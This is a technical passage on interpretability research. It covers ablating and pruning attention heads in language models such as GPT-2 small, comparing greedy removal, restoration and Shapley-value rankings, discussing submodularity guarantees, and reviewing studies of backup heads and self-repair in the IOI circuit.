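However, the Shapley ranking is not always better. If we remove only one head from Game 2, the best choice is D at 1.5, but following the Shapley ranking means removing E or F at 2.

This is a problem for any procedure that produces a single order of removal, because each set along the order contains the one before it. The least damaging single head to remove is {D}, and the least damaging pair is {E, F}, which does not contain D, so no order can be optimal at both sizes. The most damaging sets in Game 1 are not nested either, since {C} is the most damaging single head and {A, B} is the most damaging pair.

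One remedy is beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* tried it on whole layers alongside greedy removal. In Game 2, keeping the two best sets is enough to find the optimum, because the first step keeps {E} as well as {D}, and {E} leads to {E, F}. But if the model had two heads like D, they would fill both places and the search would miss the optimum again.

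Another remedy is to start with everything ablated and, at each step, restore the component that brings back the most performance. In Game 2, restoring D brings back 1.5 points, while restoring E or F alone brings back nothing. If we need to restore one head, the procedure therefore restores D and leaves out E and F, which is the optimal pair to remove. If we need to restore two, it still starts with D and then restores E or F without any gain, although restoring E and F together would have been best.

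| How the two heads are chosen | Game 1 | Cost | Game 2 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ranking, single ablations | A, B | 6 | D and E or F | 3.5 |
| Fixed ranking, Shapley values | A, B | 6 | E, F | 2 |
| Greedy removal | C and A or B | 4 | D and E or F | 3.5 |
| Restoring from full ablation | C and A or B | 4 | E, F | 2 |
| Exact optimum | C and A or B | 4 | E, F | 2 |

Restoration can also miss important components when more than two must work together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* gives the example of a function of three inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one input with a random value makes the output no better than a coin toss, so removing one input does as much harm as removing all three. If all three have been removed, restoring any one or two of them does not improve the output. A search that restores components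 one at a time therefore cannot distinguish these inputs from useless ones until it restores the third.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

The best-known mathematical result on greedy selection, from 1978, is sometimes cited as a general reason to trust it. The result applies to maximisation, which here means greedy damage search. It assumes that removing another component never lowers the damage c and that c is submodular, meaning that the damage added by removing a component never grows as more of the others are removed. Under these conditions, removing k greedily chosen components does at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the greatest damage that removing any k components could do. For large k, this fraction approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running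 time can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

To prove the bound, suppose we add all k members of the most damaging set to the set the search has reached. Together they would close the gap between the current damage and the maximum. Because marginal effects never grow as components are added, the effects of adding each member alone sum to at least that gap, so at least one member closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the remaining gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap.

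Redundancy violates the condition. In Game 1, removing B does no damage to the intact model but does 6 points of damage once A has been removed. If the condition held, the search for k = 2 would be guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the greatest possible damage, but it reached only 4 points out of 6, or about 67%. If removing C did only 0.1 points of damage instead of 4, the search would reach 0.1 out of 6.

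Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, extended the guarantee to functions that are only approximately submodular. Their problem was choosing variables for a linear regression, with the greedy method adding whichever variable most improved the fit. They defined a submodularity ratio γ, which in the notation used here is the smallest value of

Σ c(j | L) / [c(L ∪ S) − c(L)], summed over the members j of S

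L is any part of the greedily chosen set, including the empty set, and S is any group of up to k components outside L. The ratio is the sum of the individual effects of the components in S divided by their joint effect. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) defines it for general set functions. The greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the maximum, which is again about 63% when γ = 1. For A and B in the intact model, the ratio is (0 + 0)/6, so γ = 0 and the guarantee is zero. The result is the same for any group of heads that can each be removed alone without loss, but not all together.

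Neither guarantee covers greedy removal, which aims to minimize loss. *Performance guarantees of forward and reverse greedy algorithms* (Karaca, Tihanyi and Kamgarpour, 2021) addresses that problem, with applications such as removing actuators from a control network. It again assumes that removals never lower the loss, and it limits how much marginal effects can change. As other components are removed, a component's marginal effect can rise to at most 1/γ times its earlier value and fall to no less than (1 − α) times that value. (This γ is a stricter version of Das and Kempe's ratio.) The loss from the greedy set is then at most 1/(γ(1 − α)) times the optimum. For example, if marginal effects can at most double or halve, the loss is no more than four times the optimum.

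In Game 2, F's marginal effect falls from 2 to 0, so α = 1 and the bound is infinite. The actual loss can also be as large as we like. Suppose ten heads are useful only together and jointly contribute 2 points, while ten others independently contribute 1.9 points each. Greedy removal of ten heads removes the independent ones and loses 19 points, although removing the other ten would lose only 2.

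Redundancy alone can also cause greedy removal to pick the wrong heads. Suppose X is a backup for both Y and Z. Removing X does no damage, and removing Y or Z does 0.1 each while X remains. Without X, removing either does 3.1. If two heads must go, greedy removal takes X first and then Y or Z, for a total damage of 3.1, while removing Y and Z would have done only 0.2. Greedy removal starts with a head that does little in the intact model, even when keeping it would let several others be removed with less damage.

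*The Reverse Greedy Algorithm for the Metric k-Median Problem* (Chrobak, Kenyon and Young, 2006) analyses a well-behaved case of this kind. The algorithm repeatedly closes the facility whose closure least increases the total distance from customers to their nearest open facilities. Losing a facility matters more once its neighbours have closed, so the facilities are redundant in the same sense. In the worst case, the ratio of the algorithm's total distance to the optimum grows with the number of points n, at a rate between log n / log log n and log n. Even this modest guarantee relies on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third, and the effects of removing components from a neural network need not obey any such rule.

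Restoring components from full ablation works better when components are redundant. If a component's marginal effect never shrinks as others are removed, restoring components has diminishing returns, and the 1978 guarantee applies to the performance regained. But if the best set would restore all 10 lost points, the guarantee still allows a result that restores only 6.3 and leaves 3.7 lost.

| Search | Aim | Marginal effects as others go | Guarantee |
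| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy damage search | Highest cost | Never grow | At least 63% of the maximum |
| Restoring from full ablation | Most performance regained | Never shrink | At least 63% of the maximum |
| Greedy removal | Lowest cost | Limited growth and shrinkage | At most 1/(γ(1 − α)) times the minimum |

### Interactions in GPT-2 small

The drops in margin measured in GPT-2 small do not meet these conditions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a version in which all the names were different and none appeared twice. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with outputs from the paired sentence lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The same pattern held in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd sentences cannot explain it. Removing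 the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the margin by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been removed, so whether these heads appear useful or harmful depends on the order of removal.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that even tests of a single head involve interactions of this kind. They compare two versions of activation patching. In one, an ordinary resample ablation, the model reads the original sentence but one head's output comes from the paired sentence. The other swaps the two sentences, which measures what the head contributes when the rest of the computation no longer carries information about the original names. The two tests roughly correspond to removing the head first and removing it last, so the difference between their results is the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

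| Head | Role | Effect with the rest intact | Effect with the rest replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 0.29 | 2.58 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −0.47 | 1.09 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 8.6 | Steers name-movers away from the repeated name | 1.21 | −0.02 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 |

Head 9.9 ranks first among the 144 heads in the second test but twelfth in the first. Head 9.6 ranks second in the second test but 142nd in the first, so a ranking based on the intact model would put it among the first heads removed. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern. They matter only while other parts of the circuit can use the information they provide, much like E and F in Game 2. Across all heads, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

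The choice of paired sentence affects the size of these interactions. When the pairs only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92, and on a grammar task where one word changed between singular and plural it was 0.996. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is no larger than the product of the change in the head's output, the change in the signals that bypass it, and the curvature of the later computation. If later layers responded linearly, the interaction would be zero. The first two factors are small when the paired sentences are similar, so finding little interaction with such a pair does not rule it out for larger changes.

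They also measured pairs of components. The clearest redundancy was between two MLP blocks on a task where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second block (MLP1) alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third (MLP2) alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. Removing MLP2 therefore lowers the score by 0.517 if it is removed first and by 0.733 if it is removed after MLP1. The submodularity ratio for this pair is the sum of the separate effects divided by the joint effect, 0.891/1.107, or 0.80. Since γ is the smallest ratio over all groups, the guarantee for damage search is at most 55% here, even if the other conditions hold. On the IOI task, the joint damage from Gong and colleagues' eleven name-movers and backups was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, which would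 limit the guarantee to about 41% for sets of at least that size.

Complementarity was just as easy to find on the IOI task. The four heads that steer the name-movers rely on nine earlier heads for information about the repeated name. All 36 pairs of one head from each group had negative interactions. The strongest, between heads 8.6 and 5.5, was −0.50. The damage from removing 5.5 is 1.08 in the intact model but only about 0.58 after 8.6 is removed. Greedy removal would have to incur the damage from removing one of the two heads before the damage from removing the other fell.

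A head's effect can also change sign. Removing head 10.7 from the intact model improves performance by 1.25, but removing it after the three name-movers lowers performance by 0.27. In greedy removal aimed at preserving the margin, this head would probably be removed early and classed as harmful, while in a run where the name-movers had already been removed, it would be classed as useful.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, which gives each head 512 marginal effects, one for every combination of the other nine. For head 8.6 these effects range from 0.32 to 1.82, so it always helps, but by very different amounts. For head 9.6 they range from −1.21 to 0.19. Four of the ten heads, including all three name-movers, help in some combinations and do harm in others. The study's single-head score restores one head while the other nine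 stay ablated, so a low score does not mean that removing the head from the intact model would do little damage.

The interaction between two heads also depends on the rest of the set. For each pair, the researchers recorded the strongest complementarity and the strongest redundancy across all combinations of the other eight heads. Pairs of name-movers averaged 0.27 for complementarity and 0.17 for redundancy, so the same two heads can be complementary in one setting and redundant in another. Pairs that combine head 5.5 with one of the four steering heads were much more consistent, at 0.38 and 0.003. This agrees with the negative interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between these heads, although they used resampled values instead of means. For the name-movers, a table of pairwise interactions from the intact model could give the wrong sign once a few other heads are removed.

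## How later components compensate for early removals

A head removed early in a pruning run may be late in the network, even in the last layer. Its position in the network determines which other components its removal can affect, because within one forward pass each layer reads only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Removing head 5.5 can therefore change the output of any head from layer 6 onwards, but removing head 8.6 cannot change the output of head 5.5. Removing a head also cannot change the output of other heads in the same layer, because they all read the stream at the same point.

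Marginal effects, however, change in both directions and by the same amount. For any two components u and v,

c(u | {v}) − c({u}) = c(v | {u}) − c({v})

because both sides equal the interaction of the pair. Head 5.5, for example, does the same computation whether or not 8.6 is present. It matters less without 8.6 because one of the heads that used its output is missing.

A pruning run measures only how much each removal affects the model's performance, so it doesn't show whether a removal changed another component's output or only changed how much that output matters. To find out, an experimenter has to compare the component's outputs before and after the removal.

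### The name-movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues made this comparison for the three name-mover heads of GPT-2 small. They measured each head's direct contribution to the margin, which excludes any effect its output has through later heads. They then set the name-movers' outputs to zero and measured again.

| | Intact model | Name-movers removed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
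| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions do not quite add up to the margin because other terms in the stream, such as the MLP outputs, also contribute.

The name-movers contributed almost as much as the whole margin, yet removing them reduced it by only 0.28. The eight heads that researchers call backups roughly tripled their contribution, which offset 1.11 of the loss. The other 133 heads offset slightly more by going from a negative total to a positive one, so by this measure the backups provided only about half of the compensation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the margin in the intact model, are the most likely source of much of the rest, although Gong and colleagues give only a total for the 133 heads.

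Not all eight backups can react to the removal. Two of them, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and the name-movers are in layers 9 and 10, so removing the name-movers cannot change what these two heads compute. Their direct contribution can change only through the final normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model converts it into logits. Removing 9.6 and 9.9 can change what the backups in layer 10 compute, but removing 10.0 cannot.

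The backups became more important with each name-mover removed. In the intact model, removing one backup lowered the margin by 0.046 on average. This drop rose to 0.059 with one name-mover already removed, 0.083 with two, and 0.102 with all three, while the effect of removing a random head stayed near 0.01. The backups' outputs grew by only 15% in size, which suggests that their larger contribution came mostly from a change in the content of those outputs.

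The redundancy lies entirely between the two groups. Removing the three name-movers together had an effect of 0.28, slightly less than the 0.30 sum of their separate effects. Removing the eight backups together had an effect of 0.30, compared with a sum of 0.37. Testing each group by itself would have revealed no redundancy in either. But removing all eleven heads had an effect of 1.30, compared with a sum of 0.67. The effect of removing the backups is therefore 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 after the name-movers have been removed.

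### What a greedy run would suggest

Gong and colleagues did not run greedy removal, so what follows is an inference from these figures and the measured effects of head 10.7.

A greedy run that removes heads to keep the IOI margin as high as possible would probably start with 10.7, because removing it from the intact model raises the margin. The effect of removing 10.7 on the margin is 1.52 lower once the name-movers are gone. The symmetry between marginal effects also holds for groups, so removing the name-movers must lower the margin by 1.52 more once 10.7 is gone than it does in the intact model. The greedy run would therefore eliminate much of the compensation at its first step, and its later measurements would show that removing the name-movers lowers the margin substantially. A fixed ranking would keep using scores from the intact model, in which 10.7 makes removing the name-movers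 appear to do little harm.

This advantage depends on what the run measures. If the run penalised every change in the model's output, not just a lower margin, there would be no particular reason to remove 10.7 early.

The run would probably remove the backups next, since removing one has an average effect of 0.046, compared with about 0.10 for a name-mover. With all eight backups gone, the effect of removing the three name-movers rises from 0.28 to 1.00, even excluding the effect of 10.7. The run would then keep the name-movers until late, and a reader would call them essential and the backups dispensable.

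But if the experimenter had removed the name-movers first, the damage from removing the backups would have risen from 0.30 to 1.02, and the reader would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Name-mover 9.6 could easily be removed first when the experimenter uses resampled values, because it then ranks near the bottom in the intact model. Neither order alone would show that each group can compensate for the other's removal.

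### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Greedy removal already measures how much each remaining head matters after earlier removals. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, subtracts how much the head mattered in the intact model. The user supplies a set S, here the three name-movers, and the method scores each other head u by

growth(u) = E[z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})] − E[z(∅) − z({u})]

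where z(S) is the model's full list of logits with S ablated, and E measures the size of a change in that list. If the logit of token i changes by v_i, then

E(v) = average over inputs of Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

Here p_i is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. The score subtracts v̄ because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions. A head that has the same effect before and after S is removed scores zero, however important it is. The score measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a head that becomes more harmful can score as high as one that becomes more useful.

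The method needs two ablations per candidate, which takes under six seconds for all the heads of GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Gong and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the eight known backups among the 141 heads left after removing the name-movers. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

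| How heads are ranked | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Size of effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the size of the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in the gradient-based score | 0.938 |
| Similarity of activity to the name-movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

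Re-measuring each head's effect after the removal helped somewhat in finding backups, but subtracting its original effect helped much more, since a head with a large effect after a removal may have had one all along. Ablations and gradients performed almost equally well, so gradient scores, which take little compute, can find these backups if they are calculated both before and after the removal.

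The last two rows weaken the claim that backups are hidden in intact models. Gong and colleagues prove only that a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can fail to reveal a backup. Comparing heads with each other can reveal one, and the backups' outputs tend to be large on the same inputs as the name-movers' outputs. This comparison worked partly because the backups were all in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, similarity of activity gave an AUC of only 0.776, while the growth score still gave 0.909. The attention measure did well because it uses knowledge of which word is the right answer.

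The growth score is also more useful for ranking heads than for identifying exactly which ones are backups. Its top eight heads included four of the eight backups, and its top 20 included about six. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one, instead of subtracting, put all eight backups in the top 20.

Testing against the known backups risks circularity, because Wang and colleagues originally identified them by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five such heads, three of them documented backups. The growth score identified the five with an AUC of 0.983.

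To check that the score depends on which heads are missing, and not just on damage in general, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the backups ranked slightly lower than they would by chance.

A related check by Gong and colleagues matters more for pruning. The AUC fell to 0.92 when they added one unrelated head to the three name-movers, and to 0.74 when they added four. Someone who kept the first-round measurements from a greedy run could subtract them from later rounds in the same way. But after dozens of removals, most of the missing heads will be unrelated to any one mechanism, so a rise in a head's marginal effect will no longer show which of them it was backing up.

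### Stopping the backups from reacting

A head's effect can grow even if the head has repaired nothing. To test for repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers while holding other heads at their outputs from the intact model. If those heads normally repair the damage by changing their outputs, the margin should fall further when their outputs are held fixed.

Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by another 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. So the backups' reaction does protect the margin, but it explains only part of the repair. The name-movers contributed 2.52 directly, yet removing them lowered the margin by 0.28, and freezing the backups accounted for only a quarter of that 2.24 difference. Other heads may have reacted more strongly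 when the backups were frozen.

The freezing test does not identify backups by itself. Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest on the best gradient-based score in the intact model caused a loss of 1.36, more than freezing the backups did, though none of the eight is a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore treat a large loss as a sign that a set of heads takes part in the repair, and use other tests to judge whether it is the right set. In one of these tests, adding their top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups reduced its error in predicting the effect of removing the name-movers from 0.47 to 0.24.

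### Proposed causes

McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They found it between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and also found that late MLP blocks reduce the model's support for its leading answer. In 2024, McDougall and colleagues described a similar effect in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict. When the name-movers stop promoting "Mary", the head therefore has less to suppress.

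Also in 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block reads it and again before producing the logits, so removing a large term makes the remaining terms larger after rescaling. They traced another part to a few late MLP neurons that counteract an upstream head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

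Normalisation does not explain the backups in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their intact values, the backups kept 81% of the growth in their effect. The average growth of the other heads became negative, which made the backups easier to distinguish from them and raised the AUC to 0.983.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for a missing signal oppose that signal whenever it is present, and that ablation merely releases them from doing so. To test this, they weakened a signal by degrees instead of deleting it, because the single measurement from a deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion to it.

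They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. The components were much smaller than heads, mostly single MLP neurons. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two neurons that accounts for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then set the activation of each core neuron to

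a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. At a dose λ of 1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. At each dose, they measured the contribution of later components to the verdict, by replacing a component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording the fall in the margin. They found that the contribution of a component r approximately follows a straight line:

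E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept own_r is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ_r is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight because it opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on.

One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. It lowers the margin by 1.06 when the core works normally and by 0.33 when the core is neutral, and raises the margin by 0.40 when the core is reversed. If deleting the core happened to leave it neutral, an experimenter would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call this a repair. Ahmad and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the slope the neuron had before the deletion.

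Of the 81 components that the cores could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions do not describe the networks as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

The evidence that the response follows a straight line is weaker. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and these lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. But a slightly curved line predicted the same points about six times better by their measure of error, so they claim only that a straight line is a good first approximation. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. They also tested the four larger models on only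 one task, at one position in the text.

The replacement value also matters because replacing a core activation with a value v amounts to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, which varies between input pairs and can be very large when Δ is small. On the IOI task, mean-ablating name-mover head 9.9 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of sentence pairs, and mean-ablating head 9.6 did so for 40%. Removing two heads by the same method can therefore disturb later components to quite different degrees.

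### Do the two accounts conflict?

Gong and colleagues attribute the compensation to dormant backups that become active after a removal, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute it to constant opposition that a removal lifts. Much of the difference between these explanations is in the wording.

The simplest evidence is the invisible backup that Gong and colleagues constructed, with the output q + (1 − q)b, where q is the state of the main pathway. With b = 1, the backup contributes 1 − q. If q can take values between 0 and 1, this is a straight line with an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1, so the backup's contribution rises by as much as q falls. In the intact model, q is 1, so the intercept and slope cancel and the backup contributes nothing.

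Gong and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. Besides removing the name-movers completely, they reduced these heads' outputs in four equal steps and measured how much performance fell on average when they then removed one backup.

| Reduction in name-mover outputs | Cost of removing one backup |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

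The performance loss rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step. There is no threshold at which the backups switch on, and the steady rise is what we would expect if they responded proportionally. But the table gives averages, so it could hide individual heads with sharper responses.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit by varying the signal of heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measuring the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The slopes of the six documented backups in those layers add up to only −0.26, and two of them were indistinguishable from zero. Even the third name-mover, 10.0, had a slope of −0.055, so it partly compensates for the other two.

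A head with a negative slope can still help performance. Removing one of the documented backups from the intact model lowers the margin slightly, by 0.046 on average. These heads contribute less while the name-movers are working, but they still contribute, so "opposition" is a rather poor description of them, though it fits head 10.7 well.

Studies disagree most clearly about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues describe it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when three name-movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found its slope too small to pass their test, but they varied two name-movers instead of removing three, and they measured the head's total effect, including any effect through later heads. When they reanalysed their data with a different reference point, all ten heads passed, including 10.6, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice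 of measurement.

Compensators also affect each other. Head 11.10 at first did not follow the straight-line law, because its contribution fell and then rose as the name-movers' signal weakened. It receives much of that signal through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name-movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, from −0.070 to −0.270. A greedy run that removes 10.7 first would also change how 11.10 responds to later removals.

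It is still an open question whether some components do nothing until the main pathway fails beyond some point, and only then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule this out, and the construction with q and b does not require it. Even an experimenter who weakened the signal slightly and looked for small responses would miss such a component.

Which account is right matters little for pruning. A constant slope is itself an interaction, so a ranking from the intact model will be wrong for a counterweight just as it is for a dormant backup. The constant-slope account may make it possible to find compensators without removing anything, because the alignment between what the core writes and what a later component reads can be calculated from the weights. In the four larger models, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55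 to 0.82. However, the alignment can't be used to tell whether a component is a counterweight or a relay.

### How common is compensation?

Nearly everything known about individual backup heads comes from one task in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads from the same model, including the name-movers, and used three kinds of prompt for each group. In each of the 12 cases, they froze the remaining heads one at a time and measured how much repair was lost. Heads with higher growth scores tended to contribute more to the repair in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. It was about 0.20 for the name-movers and for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, and 0.07 or less for the other two groups. A head's growth score is therefore a poor guide to how much that head repairs, even if it is good at finding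 the documented backups.

They also tested eight other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on copying repeated sequences. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten remaining heads that had the highest growth scores. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads with ten random ones. But in three models, including Llama, choosing the ten heads by their separate effects in the intact model did even more damage. Averaged over model families, choosing them by a gradient-based score from the intact model did 6.9 times the damage of choosing random heads, compared with 6.7 times for the growth score. So outside the IOI circuit, measuring heads after a removal has not consistently found more damaging sets than measuring them in the intact model.

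Other work finds redundancy on a larger scale. Gong and colleagues cite Donald Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) among the joint-ablation studies that reveal redundancy that single-component tests miss. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped the attention heads of GPT-2 small by how closely each head's output weights matched the weights later heads use to read the residual stream. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads. He then replaced the outputs of various heads with their averages and tested how well the model copied repeated blocks of random tokens.

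| Heads removed | Copying ability lost |
| --- | --- |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Head 4.11 attends to the previous token, and induction heads need information about that token. Removing 4.11 alone barely reduced the model's copying ability, and removing the other 24 heads reduced it little more than removing some random sets of that size. But removing all 25 together destroyed most of the ability, so 4.11 and the other 24 can largely compensate for each other. By contrast, the 25 heads and the five induction heads are complementary. The losses from removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, while removing both groups together caused a 94.7% loss. Some of that difference is unavoidable because the model cannot lose much more than all of its copying ability, but it would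 also arise if the induction heads depend on what the 25 supply.

The same experiment gave more extreme results in larger versions of GPT-2. Removing the five main induction heads destroyed 4.7% of the copying ability in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In GPT-2 medium, removing the whole 47-head group destroyed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random sets of the same size. The result for GPT-2 large is harder to interpret, because its group contained a quarter of all the heads and removing random sets of that size destroyed over 20%. Wang also sets aside GPT-Neo, where random removals did nearly as much damage as removing the group. None of these experiments measured whether the surviving heads changed their outputs. They establish redundancy, but some of it may involve heads that always supply the same information and don't change when other heads are removed.

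Models do not always compensate for removals. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looked for a backup circuit for telling living from lifeless things in four models of up to 4 billion parameters. After finding a circuit that restored at least 85% of the behaviour, the researchers deleted its connections and ran the same search on what was left. The best replacement circuit restored less than 0.05% of the behaviour in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

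The position of the deleted connections may explain why the result differs so much from the IOI case. The name-movers are near the end of GPT-2 small, so the earlier heads can still pass the same information to the backups after the name-movers are removed. In the animacy circuits, one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. A later component can compensate only if the information still reaches it, and deleting connections this close to the input may leave no other route. The study does not test this explanation, nor does it rule out redundancy spread over a very large number of connections, or a backup that would appear only with different sentences or a different performance measure.

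## Choosing attention heads to remove by Shapley value

The effect of removing a head depends on which heads have already been removed, so a single removal order gives only one of many possible estimates of its importance. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages this effect over all removal orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

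### The game and the formula

To apply the Shapley value to a language model, we treat its n attention heads as the players. The payoff v(A) is the model's task score when only the heads in A are working, minus its score with every head ablated. Removing a set of heads S lowers the score by c(S), which is the payoff of all the heads minus the payoff of the heads outside S. If S and head i are both off, switching i back on raises the payoff by c(i | S), the same amount that removing i after S lowers it. Averaging over orders of adding heads therefore gives the same result as averaging over orders of removing them.

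The Shapley value of head i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · c(i | S), summed over all sets S of the other heads

The fraction in brackets is the share of all n! orders in which the heads in S come first, then i, then the remaining heads. Head i is equally likely to be in any position, so on average half of the other heads come before it.

*Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. A unit that never affects the loss gets zero. Two units that play identical roles get equal values. If the loss is a weighted sum of two other losses, each unit's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those losses. The values of all the units add up to the increase in loss from removing them all.

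The formula also has a simple form in terms of interactions. An interaction counts towards whichever of its members goes last, and in a random order each member of a set T is equally likely to be that one. Hence

φ_i = Σ I(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

Each interaction is split equally among its members.

A small network from Ancona and colleagues illustrates the split. It calculates the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10 using four hidden units, one of which does nothing:

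max(x₁, x₂) = ½ max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½ (x₁ + x₂)

The intact network makes no errors, so its squared error is at a minimum and every gradient is zero. A gradient-based importance score is therefore zero for all four units. Removing the first or second unit alone raises the average squared error by 2.08, and removing the third alone raises it by 29.17. These increases sum to 33.33, but removing all the units raises the error by 50. The other 16.67 comes from two interactions of 8.33, one between the first and third units and one between the second and third. Splitting each interaction equally between its two units gives Shapley values of 6.25, 6.25 and 37.5 for the first three units, and zero for the idle fourth unit.

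### Estimating the values from random orders

An exact calculation for 144 heads would need the payoffs of 2^144 sets, or about 2.2 × 10^43. Researchers estimate the values by sampling instead:

```
repeat for many random orders of the heads:
    start from the intact model
    for each head i, in that order:
        ablate i as well and measure the score
        record the fall in the score as one sample for i
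φ(i) ← the average of the samples for i
```

Removing 144 heads one at a time in a random order takes 144 evaluations and yields one marginal effect per head. Averaging each head's effects over many such orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, but halving the error takes four times as many orders.

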